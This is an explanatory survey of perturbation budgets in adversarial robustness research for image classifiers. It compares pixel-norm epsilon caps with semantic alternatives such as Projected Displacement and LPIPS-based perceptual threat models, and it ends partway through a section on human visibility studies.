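# Semantic perturbation budgets as an alternative to pixel-norm epsilon in adversarial robustness research

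## What is a perturbation budget, and why is it usually a pixel norm?

Adversarial robustness research studies how machine learning models behave when someone deliberately alters their inputs to make them fail. Most of it concerns image classifiers, programs that assign an image one label from a fixed list, such as "horse" or "garbage truck". Nearly all of them are now neural networks. Researchers testing a classifier must limit how far the attacker may alter the image, since anyone can stop a model from answering "horse" by replacing the photograph with one of a truck. This numerical limit is called the perturbation budget. It usually caps the differences between pixel values, and the cap is written as the Greek letter epsilon (ε). Fewer papers propose a semantic budget instead, which limits changes in what the image shows or in how it looks to people.

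The true class of an image is the label that competent people would give it in its current form. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed so that the model misclassifies it, although its true class has stayed the same. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such attacks, shows a photograph of a robin that a standard network recognises with 98.23% confidence. After a change of at most 4/255 of the full brightness range to each pixel, which a viewer cannot see, the network misclassifies the bird.

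*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) splits the definition of an adversarial example into three conditions: the changed input must still be a valid input, it must keep its true label, and the model must misclassify it. A computer can check validity and misclassification in a fraction of a second. People have to judge whether the true label still applies, and they can't do so for each of the thousands of candidate images an attack program tries. Researchers therefore use closeness as a substitute, assuming that an image close enough to the original still shows the same thing. Most of the disagreement over budgets is about how good that assumption is.

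A threat model specifies an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The perturbation budget is part of the capabilities and defines which changes the attacker may make. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, want anyone who proposes a defence to state all three, because otherwise nobody can say what would refute the proposal. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). The cautious assumption about knowledge is a white-box attacker, who has the model's full design and weights. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the model's answers.

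In its general form a budget consists of a distance d and a threshold ε. Given an original image x, the attacker may use any image x′ for which

d(x, x′) ≤ ε

and no other. The definition leaves d open. It could be a difference in pixel values, an angle of rotation or a score from another neural network.

Test results are summarised by attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs that the model gets wrong, and robust accuracy, the share of inputs that it still classifies correctly under attack within the budget. The two need not add up to 100%, because some researchers attack only the images that the model initially got right. A model that is right on 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% of attacked ones has an attack success rate of 24.7% if every test image counts, and 19.6% if only the initially correct ones do.

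Robust accuracy is defined over every image in the allowed set, which is too many to test. Researchers instead report accuracy under the best attack they ran. This figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a better attack can lower it. They also score the model against the original label throughout, which is why Muthukumar and colleagues describe robust accuracy as a measure of stability, not correctness. If a change within the budget did turn the horse into something else, a model that classified the new image correctly would be marked wrong.

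### Pixel norms

For images, d is nearly always an L-p norm of the difference between x and x′. Write δ for that difference, a list with one number for each colour value in the image. For p of 1 or more, the norm is

‖δ‖p = (Σ |δi|^p)^(1/p)

and the choice of p settles which changes count as large. With p = 2 it is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add them up, take the root. As p grows without limit the biggest entry swamps the rest, and the L-infinity norm is simply the largest change to any single value. The L0 "norm" (not strictly a norm) ignores size altogether and counts how many entries changed; in image work researchers often count whole pixels.

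A colour image 224 pixels on a side, a common input size for classifiers trained on the ImageNet photo collection, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, each on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255. An L-infinity cap of 8/255 lets every value change by up to eight steps at once. If they all change by eight steps, the L2 size of the change is √150,528 × 8/255, or about 12.2, and the L0 count is at its maximum of 50,176 pixels. An L2 cap of 12.2 would allow the same faint change across the whole image. It would also let an attacker turn a 7-by-7 black square pure white and leave every other pixel alone, which the L-infinity cap would forbid because each value in the square changes by the full range.

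On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 images in ten classes, the usual caps are 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. On ImageNet, the usual L-infinity cap is 4/255. The L-infinity cap on CIFAR-10 is considerably looser than the L2 cap, because changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L2 size of about 1.7. L0 budgets vary more with the model under test. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) allows 5 or 10 changed pixels against an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, 20 against robust ones, and 20, 50 or 100 on ImageNet.

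### How attacks and training use the budget

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it central to both testing and training. PGD tries to increase the model's loss, which is high when the model gives the right label a low probability. Under an L-infinity cap, PGD runs as follows.

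1. Start from the original image plus a small random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives, for each pixel value, the direction of change that would raise the loss.
3. Move every value by a small fixed step in that direction.
4. If the result has left the allowed set, move it back to the nearest point inside. This is the projection.
5. Clip the values to the valid brightness range and return to step 2.

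In symbols, with step size α and loss L, steps 2 to 4 are

δ ← Proj(δ + α · sign(∇L))

Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with seven steps of 2/255 and a cap of 8/255. A value that was originally 100 on the 0–255 scale and started the attack at 103 could move to 105, 107 and then 109, and the projection would bring it back to 108. Under L-infinity, the projection simply limits the change to each value to the cap. The L2 projection is almost as simple. *Frame the adversary* (Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues, 2026) gives the current form of the L2 attack, in which the attacker divides the gradient by its own length before stepping. If the total change δ is then too long, multiplying it by ε/‖δ‖ brings it back to the edge of the ball.

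Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. For each batch of training images, the program runs PGD against the model as it currently stands, keeps the original labels, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a minimum over a maximum,

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the model's weights and y for the original label. The attacker solves the inner problem and the trainer the outer one. A classical result, Danskin's theorem, implies that the gradient at the worst-case image is a valid direction for improving the weights. Its conditions do not strictly hold for neural networks, whose loss has kinks, and PGD finds the worst case only approximately. So the evidence that the method works is experimental. Restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around the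 same image, they found many different end points with very similar losses, which suggests that a single run seldom misses much. Their wider CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step attack, against 87.3% on clean images.

The label y in that formula never changes, so adversarial training relies on the budget's underlying assumption that every allowed image has the true class y. If some allowed images have a different true class, adversarial training teaches the model to mislabel them.

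The compute required by the attack loop explains much of the choice of distance. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a training iteration with the usual 10-step attack takes nine times the compute of an ordinary one. Their best model trained on 300 million synthetic images, which at ten steps each means about three billion projections for a single pass. Projection adds little compute when it only means cutting numbers off at a cap. If d were the output of a neural network (as with LPIPS, a learned perceptual distance), every check of the budget would need another run of that network. No simple formula would give the nearest allowed image, so each attack step would need its own search for it.

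Even a modest change to the plain norm requires some mathematics. Kouni and colleagues weight the L2 norm by how a perturbation breaks down into localised wave patterns, so the allowed set is an ellipsoid, longer in some directions than in others, instead of a ball. They had to derive a new gradient step and a new projection before they could run PGD with this norm.

### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

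The main public scoreboard is RobustBench, which ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four white-box and black-box attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of ordinary models with that of all 186 adversarially trained models in RobustBench's four pixel-norm tracks, with entries up to 2024. The table below gives the averages in per cent. The last column is the gap in clean accuracy, in percentage points, to an ordinary model of the same or a closely related architecture.

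| Track and budget | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | 53.44 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | 76.36 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | 32.12 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | 46.69 | −8.52 |

The leader on the CIFAR-10 L-infinity track has 75.28% accuracy under attack and 93.6% on clean images. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four robust classifiers on ImageNet, and the strongest had 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack on a sample of 1,000 images. Scale raises robust accuracy further, to 71.0% for a one-billion-parameter model trained on a billion images.

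Progress on CIFAR-10 has been slow for a toy dataset. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues raised the record for robust accuracy from 71.07% to 73.71%. Muthukumar and colleagues say the leaderboard has reached a plateau, and newer results do not contradict this. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) add random noise to the image and then smooth it before classification. They report 74.32% under AutoAttack and 73.00% under a version of the attack that accounts for the randomness. They suspect that some of the extra robustness at larger budgets comes from gradient masking, where a defence spoils the gradients that an attack relies on without removing the adversarial examples.

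Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted curves to many training runs and predicted that robustness on this benchmark will level off near 90% no matter how much computing anyone uses. Reaching that level with present methods would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or, by their estimate, about 3,000 years on 25,000 current chips.

All these figures are for one value of ε, and the ranking of defences may change at another. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) plots robust accuracy against the size of the budget and shows pairs of defences whose curves cross, so that one leads at the benchmark's reference ε and the other leads at larger budgets.

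### The case for the pixel norm

Carlini and colleagues defend the pixel norm because it makes robustness claims testable, though they call it "highly limited" in the same passage. Hardly anyone defends it as a theory of what images mean. If a defense is claimed to withstand L2 changes up to 1.5, an attack must break it with changes within that limit. Any laboratory can compute whether the attack succeeded and get the same answer, without human raters or an auxiliary network whose version might change.

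Muthukumar and colleagues want to replace the norm, but they grant that it is a natural starting point because it is the same for every task, easy to evaluate and easy to project onto. RobustBench justifies continued interest in norm-robust models by listing their uses, including transfer learning, interpretability and resistance to kinds of change not covered in training. These are good reasons to build such models, but they are not evidence about whether ε tracks changes in meaning.

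Carlini and colleagues also argue that a model robust to small pixel changes may still fail against a realistic attacker, but a model that fails against small pixel changes will almost certainly fail against that attacker too. This seems right when the attacker can also make small pixel changes. The argument is weaker when the attacker can only rotate the camera, since a model might be robust to every rotation and still fail on pixel noise.

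Defenders of the norm can also argue that a small enough ε keeps every allowed image in its true class, so nobody has to check the labels. This fails when ε is large. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who may change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey rectangle. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the assumption mostly holds. Bartoldson and colleagues attacked 10,000 test images, and 2,629 of them fooled their best model. They had three members of their own team and GPT-4 label those 2,629, and judged that 727 no longer fitted their original label. If the other 7,371 all kept their labels, as the team assumed, the guarantee failed for about 7% of the test set. That is tolerable when the leading models err on a quarter of the images, but it would be a severe problem if they erred on a tenth.

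### Unrestricted attacks and semantic budgets

Mądry and colleagues chose the L-infinity ball as a first approximation of visual similarity and identified better notions of similarity as future work. Some of that work allows unrestricted adversarial examples, in which no norm limits the pixel changes.

The experiment of Reznik and colleagues suggests how norm-robust models behave when pixel changes are not capped. They used a generative model, a network that produces images from a list of numbers, to search for pictures that one robust classifier would confidently put in one class and a second robust classifier in another. There was no original photograph, so there was no pixel distance for ε to limit. Instead, they limited the generator's inputs. Its starting list of random numbers could have an L2 norm of at most 11.5, and it could blend only the two disputed classes. Sixty people then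 chose between the two classes for the resulting 1,008 images. Each of the four classifiers matched the people's choices about half the time, but two models that always disagree on a two-way choice must average 50% between them, so this is weaker evidence against the classifiers than it seems. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that played no part in making the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

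Without a pixel norm, another limit has to stop the attacker from replacing the image with a picture of a truck. Semantic budgets still cap a number, but that number measures something other than pixel change. A perceptual budget caps a learned distance, computed by a neural network, that is meant to match how different two images look to people. A budget in natural units caps a specific kind of change on its own scale, such as rotation in degrees. A latent-space budget caps how far the attacker may move in the internal coordinates that a generative model turns into an image. An interpolation budget caps a weight between 0 and 1 that measures how far the attacker has moved a representation from a source towards a target.

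## When does pixel distance fail to track what an image shows?

Pixel distance can overstate or understate how much a change affects what an image shows. Some changes are large in pixels but leave the true class the same, so a pixel budget excludes them even though a good classifier should handle them. A pixel budget also allows some small changes that turn the image into something else. Models can make two corresponding kinds of error. In a sensitivity failure, such as an ordinary adversarial example, the model changes its answer although the true class has stayed the same. In an invariance failure, the model keeps its answer although the true class has changed.

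### Harmless changes with a large norm

If a 32-by-32 RGB image is black on the left half and white on the right, moving the edge by one pixel flips one column of 32 pixels. The picture looks the same, but the L-infinity size of the change is 1, which is the maximum and about 32 times the usual cap of 8/255. Its L2 size is √96, or about 9.8, nearly 20 times the usual cap of 0.5. Raising the L-infinity cap to 1 would allow this shift, but it would also allow every other possible image.

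The effect is nearly as strong in photographs, although their edges are softer. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) measured two CIFAR-10 images, a dog and a horse, that other researchers had rotated or shifted slightly until a classifier mislabeled them as a cat and a truck. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 pixel values had changed in each image. The L2 distance was at least 15.83 and the L-infinity distance at least 0.87.

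A different choice of p would not fix this. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) had 68 participants, 42 of whom passed the attention checks, strengthen a change to a photograph one step at a time and stop when they could just see it. Each change moved s values by the same amount a, so its norm was a·s^(1/p). If a p-norm tracked visibility, two changes with the same s would become visible at the same a, whatever p is. On a photograph of a cat, the researchers changed 288 red values. The median participant noticed the change at 62 brightness steps when the values were scattered at random, but at 37 when they were around the cat's eyes. The norm with p = 3 came closest to the human data, but it didn't fit, and neither did several alternatives, including the distance between a neural network's internal representations of the images.

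This experiment concerns imperceptibility, which is separate from label preservation. A cat with visibly altered eyes is still a cat, so a budget meant to preserve the class could be much looser than one meant to hide the change. It would still need a suitable measure of the change's size.

### What real attackers are free to change

Whether the changes that a pixel budget forbids matter depends on the attacker. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need an altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automatic copyright filter, but the viewers want to watch the match and will put up with cropping or a filmed television screen. A spammer who puts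 text in an image composes it from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down.

Gilmer and colleagues also ran a small test on the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, then the best defence on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. The classifier withstood L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. Gilmer and colleagues left each digit and its immediate surroundings alone and altered the rest of the image freely. The digits stayed readable, but the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a single line across the image at a random angle also fooled the classifier, and this took a median of six attempts and no knowledge of the model.

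Lowering ε does not fix sensitivity failures like these, because a smaller ball excludes even more of the harmless changes. The better reply is that the norm was never meant to describe attackers. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, dissented in a footnote, arguing that work on small norms is useful basic research that may later bear on security. That is a fair defence of the research, but it means giving up the claim that an operator can judge how safe a deployed system is from a score at 8/255.

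In his lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow uses the norm to extend labels to nearby images, and he prefers L-infinity for this. Under L0, L1 and L2, two MNIST digits of different classes can be closer together than a digit and a noisy copy of itself. For example, one pair, a 7 and a 9, is only 3.21 apart in L2. The same pair is 0.996 apart in L-infinity, almost the maximum. This makes a cap of 0.3 look very safe, but we can't infer from the distance between two digits in a dataset what images someone could construct between them.

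### Small changes that people read differently

Sharif and colleagues made such images and showed them to people. They recruited 399 participants for three studies, one per norm. Each participant labelled 25 images of a single kind: unaltered images, ordinary attack images, or images designed to mislead people as well as the model. The researchers made the ordinary attack images to fool a robust model while looking as natural as possible. The images designed to mislead people had changes of about the same size. For L0, a team member made these by hand in a photo editor. For L2 and L-infinity, a program steered the attack towards a low score on SSIM, a standard formula for how similar two images look. The table shows the average percentage of answers that matched the original label.

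| Norm and dataset | Size of change | Unaltered images | Ordinary attack | Designed to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4–5% of pixels | 95 | 97 | 3 |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93 | 89 | 57 |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91 | 79 | 36 |

The MNIST result is the clearest. Participants who saw the hand-edited digits were about as confident as the other participants (4.19 on a five-point scale), so they were evidently reading a different digit rather than guessing at an unclear one. On CIFAR-10, confidence for the edited images fell to about 3, which suggests that many of them had become hard to recognize without clearly showing another class.

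The CIFAR-10 budgets were also large. An L-infinity change of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255, and an L2 change of 6 is twelve times the usual 0.5. Sharif and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to fool people with lower thresholds. But they argue that lower thresholds may also stop an attack from finding the adversarial examples that do preserve the class, which the test is meant to find. They suggest a separate threshold for each image, but doing this at scale would require an automatic way to set it.

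### Invariance attacks

Sharif and colleagues wanted images that fool both people and models, whereas an invariance attack changes what people see in an image without changing the model's output. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) first defined these attacks in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, without limiting how much the pixels could change. They built an ImageNet classifier that could be run in reverse to reconstruct an image from its internal values, only some of which determined the class. They then combined the class-determining values of one photograph with the remaining values of another. The resulting images looked like the second photograph but received exactly the same 1,000 class probabilities as the first.

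An unlimited version of the attack proves little about robust models, because any image that a model misclassifies would count. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) therefore restricts the attack to the norm ball. Its simplest example is a digit classifier that first turns every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and every other pixel black. MNIST pixels are mostly near 0 or 1 already, so this makes the model highly robust in L-infinity. But it also erases any stroke drawn at a brightness of 0.49, so a person would see a 4 in an image that the model reduces to the part that looks like a 1.

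Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) developed this into a full test on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Their program does not query any model.

1. Take a test digit, say an 8.
2. Search the training images of every other digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, for the one nearest to the 8 under the chosen norm. Suppose it is a 3.
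3. Change the 8 towards that 3 within the budget. For L0, split the difference into clusters of pixels and apply only some of them.

The researchers made 100 images this way for each budget, and one of them also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw an image agreed on a new label. The L0 attack succeeded on 55% of images, changing an average of 25.9 of the 784 pixels. The L-infinity attack succeeded on 21% at ε = 0.3 and 37% at ε = 0.4. Hand editing succeeded on 88% at ε = 0.4, so many more digits can change class within that budget than the program's results suggest.

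They then tested whether models agreed with people on the images that had changed class. At ε = 0.3, an undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that ε never did. At ε = 0.4, the undefended network gave the new label 51% of the time, and a defence with a reported robust accuracy of 60% at that budget did so 8% of the time. The samples are small (21 images at 0.3 and 37 at 0.4), but every robust model agreed with people less often than the undefended one under both norms.

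The most awkward case is a model with a certificate, a mathematical proof that its prediction stays constant over a stated set of changes. The certificate guaranteed 87% accuracy on the MNIST test set under any L-infinity change up to 0.4. On all 100 attack images at that budget, the model kept the original label 96% of the time, consistent with the certificate. But it agreed with the human labels 63% of the time, and on the hand-made images only 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the prediction stays constant, and for many of these images the correct label had changed.

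### Why a large ball trains models to ignore content

Tramèr and colleagues trace invariance failures to a mismatch between the distance and the true classes. They call a distance aligned if every image of the same class as a given image x is closer to x than any image of another class. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true class. Because pixel norms are not aligned, some changes larger than ε*(x) preserve the class. No single ε avoids both of the resulting problems. If ε is below ε*(x), a model can satisfy the robustness test and still fail on those harmless larger changes. If ε is above ε*(x), the ball contains an image of another class, and adversarial training teaches the model to give that image the old label.

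The argument applies to any distance, including the learned ones that might replace pixel norms. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a perfectly aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because such a distance would let anyone classify a new image perfectly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. A semantic budget can therefore be better aligned than a pixel norm, but we shouldn't expect it to be perfectly aligned.

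Models trained on wrong labels can still score well on ordinary test images because datasets are less varied than the world. MNIST digits are centred and upright, and none are half-finished like those the attack produces, so nothing in the training data contradicts an overly robust rule. Tramèr and colleagues give a simple model of this. Suppose the true class is the sign of a feature x₁, which is always +1/2 or −1/2. A second feature, x₂, is always +1 or −1 and has little to do with the class in general, but nearly always matches it in the dataset. A classifier that uses only x₂ has high accuracy on this dataset and withstands L-infinity changes of up to 0.99. However, a change of just over 0.5 to x₁ can flip the true class without changing the classifier's output. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is a feature like x₂. It predicts the digit 8 quite well within the dataset, though it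 has little to do with what makes an 8.

A cap smaller than 0.3 or 0.4 would have avoided the class changes for images inside the smaller ball, but the training method causes problems even at small ε. Tramèr and colleagues trained models with ε from 0 to 0.4 and found that agreement with people on the invariance images fell as the training ε rose. Even models trained with ε below 0.1 were more vulnerable than an undefended one. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training data helped, but models trained at large ε still did worse than the undefended network.

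A smaller ε also has to work for the image in the dataset whose content is easiest to change. When the object takes up little of the picture, a change with a modest L2 norm can replace it. Tramèr and colleagues turned a goldfinch into a pineapple with an L2 change of 19, while random noise of the same size was invisible. Any L2 cap tight enough to exclude the pineapple also excludes that noise, so the test would miss any failure on it.

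All the human data here come from MNIST, where models can withstand L-infinity changes nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 cap. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST for that reason and expected the same trade-off to appear on other datasets once models became robust enough. They pointed to CIFAR-10 defences designed for perturbations of 32/255, which other researchers had already shown were large enough to morph an image from one class into another.

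### How well people read the images in the standard benchmark

Bartoldson and colleagues found 727 images at the standard cap of 8/255 that no longer fitted their label. They also tested three people on all 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their model, and the raters were 25% less accurate on these than on the clean versions. With perfect accuracy on the other 7,371 images, the raters would score 90.46% over the whole test set and GPT-4 would score 85.31%.

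In 39% of the invalid images, the model and most of the human raters gave the same "wrong" answer because the attack had created a recognisable object of another class. The benchmark counts these answers as errors, though the model was probably right. The remaining invalid images showed no clear object. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed all 727 invalid images from the benchmark, their model's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, and their estimate for people rose to 96.46%.

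These numbers are rough, since the raters also misread some of the clean thumbnails. The validity rule was lenient, because an image passed if two of the four raters (including GPT-4) chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. The study also looked only at images that had fooled the model, so it could not detect invariance failures, in which an attack changes the true class but the model keeps the old label. Any such images would be among the 7,371 that were assumed to be fine.

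The robustness of the attacked model probably matters as well. Bartoldson and colleagues cite ImageNet experiments by Gaziv and colleagues (2023), in which small L2 changes misled people more easily when the attacked network was robust. An attack can fool such a network only by changing something that people also use. If that holds in general, the share of invalid images at a fixed ε will grow as models improve, and an ε that was small enough for testing 2017 models may be too large for later ones.

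Lowering the cap would reduce the number of class changes, since a smaller ball contains fewer images of other classes. It would also raise every model's score without making any model more robust, and the higher scores would cover only changes smaller than 8/255. Dropping the invalid images leaves the budget unchanged, but attacks produce different images for each model, so someone would have to check the images again for every new model.

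### Projected Displacement

A third option is to still measure changes in pixel space but use a different distance. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, the conference version of their paper, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues propose Projected Displacement, which measures how far a change moves an image towards other classes. The score depends on the original image and on the direction of the change, so δ and −δ can get different scores.

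At an image x, they call a direction u unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the true class. Let g(x, u) be the distance to the class boundary in that direction. The score of a change δ is

d(x, δ) = max over unsafe u of [ max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u) ]

where ⟨δ, u⟩ is the length of δ's projection onto u. With the exact boundaries, any change that alters the true class scores at least 1, so a perfect classifier would be perfectly robust below that value. Pixel norms at large ε offer nothing of the kind.

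Nobody knows the exact boundaries, so the working version estimates them from training data. It takes 50 representative images from each other class, which on ImageNet makes 49,950 images. The direction from x to each one counts as unsafe, and the method assumes that the class changes halfway there. For a representative image x′, the score in that direction is then

2⟨δ, x′ − x⟩ / ‖x′ − x‖²

or zero if this is negative. A cap of 1 means that the attacker may not move more than halfway towards any of the representative images. The allowed set is convex, with flat sides, and dividing δ by its score gives a quick way back inside, so existing attacks need little modification.

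The paper's main example is a photograph of a rose hip with four changes, all of L-infinity size 240/255. On the paper's own measure, Gaussian noise scores 0.82, stronger colour saturation 0.38 and motion blur 1.30, and all three leave the fruit recognisable. The fourth change, which turns the picture into another class, scores 3.16. Any L-infinity cap that excludes the class change also excludes the three harmless changes, and Muthukumar and colleagues use this to argue against the proposal to shrink ε. Their own cut-off of 1 excludes the class change and allows the noise and the saturation, but it wrongly excludes the blur.

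A broader test used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and applied 30 styles of corruption at five strengths, treating all 150 combinations as safe. The unsafe changes were swaps, each the difference between two photographs of different classes. Many of the corruptions were as large in L-infinity as a swap. Projected Displacement separated most corruptions from the swaps about as well as DreamSim, a learned perceptual distance tuned on human judgements of similarity. However, Projected Displacement still gave high scores to severe weather and digital effects. A variant that counts only the pixels of the main object gave a background-only corruption a score of 0, compared with 1.4 for the standard version.

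They also retested robust ImageNet models under both an L-infinity cap of 16/255 and a cap on Projected Displacement. The best model's accuracy rose from 25% to 32%, and the weakest model's rose from 4% to 17%. These gains are probably overstated, because the researchers ran a standard L-infinity attack and then pulled the results back into the smaller set allowed by both caps. They acknowledge that an attack designed for that set would find more errors.

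The unsafe changes in the main test were also easy to detect, because they replaced the entire photograph, which is about the largest change possible. The formula works poorly on small edits that change the class. A projection can't be longer than the change itself, so the score is at most 2‖δ‖ / ‖x′ − x‖, where x′ is the nearest representative image. For the goldfinch that became a pineapple, ‖δ‖ was 19, so the score could reach 1 only if some representative image lay within an L2 distance of 38. On a 224-pixel image, that is an average difference of about 25/255 per value, and two unrelated photographs are rarely that similar. The working version would very likely label the pineapple safe. The exact version would label it unsafe, but only because it is given where the true class changes.

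## Can a learned perceptual distance replace the pixel norm?

The best-known learned distance, Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), measures how differently a neural network responds to two images. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) describes how to compute it.

1. Pass both images through a trained network, such as the classifiers AlexNet or VGG, and keep the activations (internal output values) of several layers.
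2. Treat each layer's output as a grid with a list of activations at every position, and scale each list to length 1.
3. Subtract one image's list from the other's, multiply each entry by a learned weight, square the results and add them up.
4. Average over the grid positions of each layer and add up the layers.

In symbols,

d(x, x₀) = Σ_l [ 1/(H_l W_l) · Σ_(h,w) ‖ω_l ⊙ (ŷ_l,hw − ŷ₀_l,hw)‖² ]

where ŷ and ŷ₀ are the scaled activations of the two images at layer l and grid position (h, w), H and W are the height and width of the grid, and ω holds the weights.

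Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to human judgements. Online workers saw a 64-by-64 pixel patch of a photograph alongside two distorted copies and chose the copy closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, shifts, colour changes, compression and artefacts typical of image-processing networks. The full dataset has 484,000 judgements, about 300,000 of which were used for fitting. In the VGG version, fitting sets only 1,472 weights and leaves the network itself unchanged.

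People agreed with one another on 73.9% of these choices. The L2 distance matched a person's choice 63.2% of the time and SSIM 63.1%, while three ordinary classifiers matched it 67.0% to 68.9% of the time before any fitting. Fitting the weights to human choices added 0.3 to 1.5 points on the output of real image-processing software, so most of the advantage over L2 comes from the trained network rather than the human data.

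The judgements rank pairs of changes, so they can't be used to determine how high LPIPS can go before people notice a change, let alone before the class changes. Zhang and colleagues also chose small patches partly to keep the picture's meaning from influencing the answers. The human data are therefore about appearance, and any sensitivity to meaning has to come from the underlying network.

### The neural perceptual threat model

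Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) use LPIPS as a perturbation budget in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. They start from an ideal quantity, the true perceptual distance d*, which is how different two images look to people. Below some threshold ε*, which may vary from image to image, people cannot tell the two apart. Their perceptual threat model allows every change with d* ≤ ε*. These changes preserve the label, since people who can't distinguish two images will give them the same label.

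Nobody can compute d*, so Laidlaw and colleagues replace it with LPIPS and call the result the neural perceptual threat model. The attacker may use any image x′ for which

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂ ≤ ε

where φ(x) is a single long vector of all the scaled activations, with each layer divided by the square root of its number of grid positions. This version leaves out the learned weights and takes a square root, so its values are not on the usual LPIPS scale. A cap of 0.5 here is 0.25 in the formula of Zhang and colleagues with all weights set to 1, and the fitted weights would change the number again.

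Giving every image in the LPIPS ball the original image's label is only as reliable as LPIPS's approximation of human perception. If LPIPS gives a low score to a visible change, the ball may contain images of another class. The threat model also leaves out visible changes that keep the class, such as a sticker on a road sign, because it is meant to cover only imperceptible changes.

### Keeping an attack inside an LPIPS ball

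Under LPIPS, there is no simple formula for finding the best small step or for projecting a point back into the ball. Laidlaw and colleagues built two attacks that work around this.

Perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD) treats the network as linear near the current image. If J is the matrix of derivatives of φ, a small change δ moves the activations by about Jδ, and the best step of LPIPS size η points along

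(JᵀJ)⁻¹ ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the attacker's loss. The inverse lengthens the step in directions to which the activations barely respond, because pixel changes cost little there. Computing it exactly would take far too long, so the attack approximates it with five rounds of a standard iterative solver. It then projects the image back into the ball. One method of projection searches along the straight line to the original image, halving the interval ten times. Another uses Newton's method and usually needs two or three steps.

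The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) lets the image leave the ball but charges for it. It maximises

L(x′) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

and starts with a small penalty weight λ of 0.01. If the result is still outside the ball, the attack multiplies λ by ten and tries again, for up to five rounds, and projects at the end if necessary. The details of the search matter. On one perceptually trained model, PPGD left 45.2% accuracy with the line search and 28.7% with Newton's method, at the same cap. LPA left 4.2% and 2.4%.

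Either a separate network or the classifier under attack can measure the distance. Laidlaw and colleagues use a separate AlexNet for all their main tests, which measures distance the same way for every classifier. Distances measured with AlexNet tend to be about twice those measured with a ResNet-50, the architecture of their classifiers, so an ε is hard to interpret without knowing which network was used.

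### How visible a change of a given size is

Laidlaw and colleagues collected 14,000 judgements of 2,800 image pairs to compare LPIPS with human perception. Each pair was a photograph from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and an attacked copy. Participants saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and then the other image, and said whether the two were the same. They called 4.1% of identical pairs different. The table gives results for seven attacks at two of the three caps tested. The spatial attack displaces pixels, the recolouring attack changes colours across the image, and the JPEG attack alters the frequency values that JPEG compression stores.

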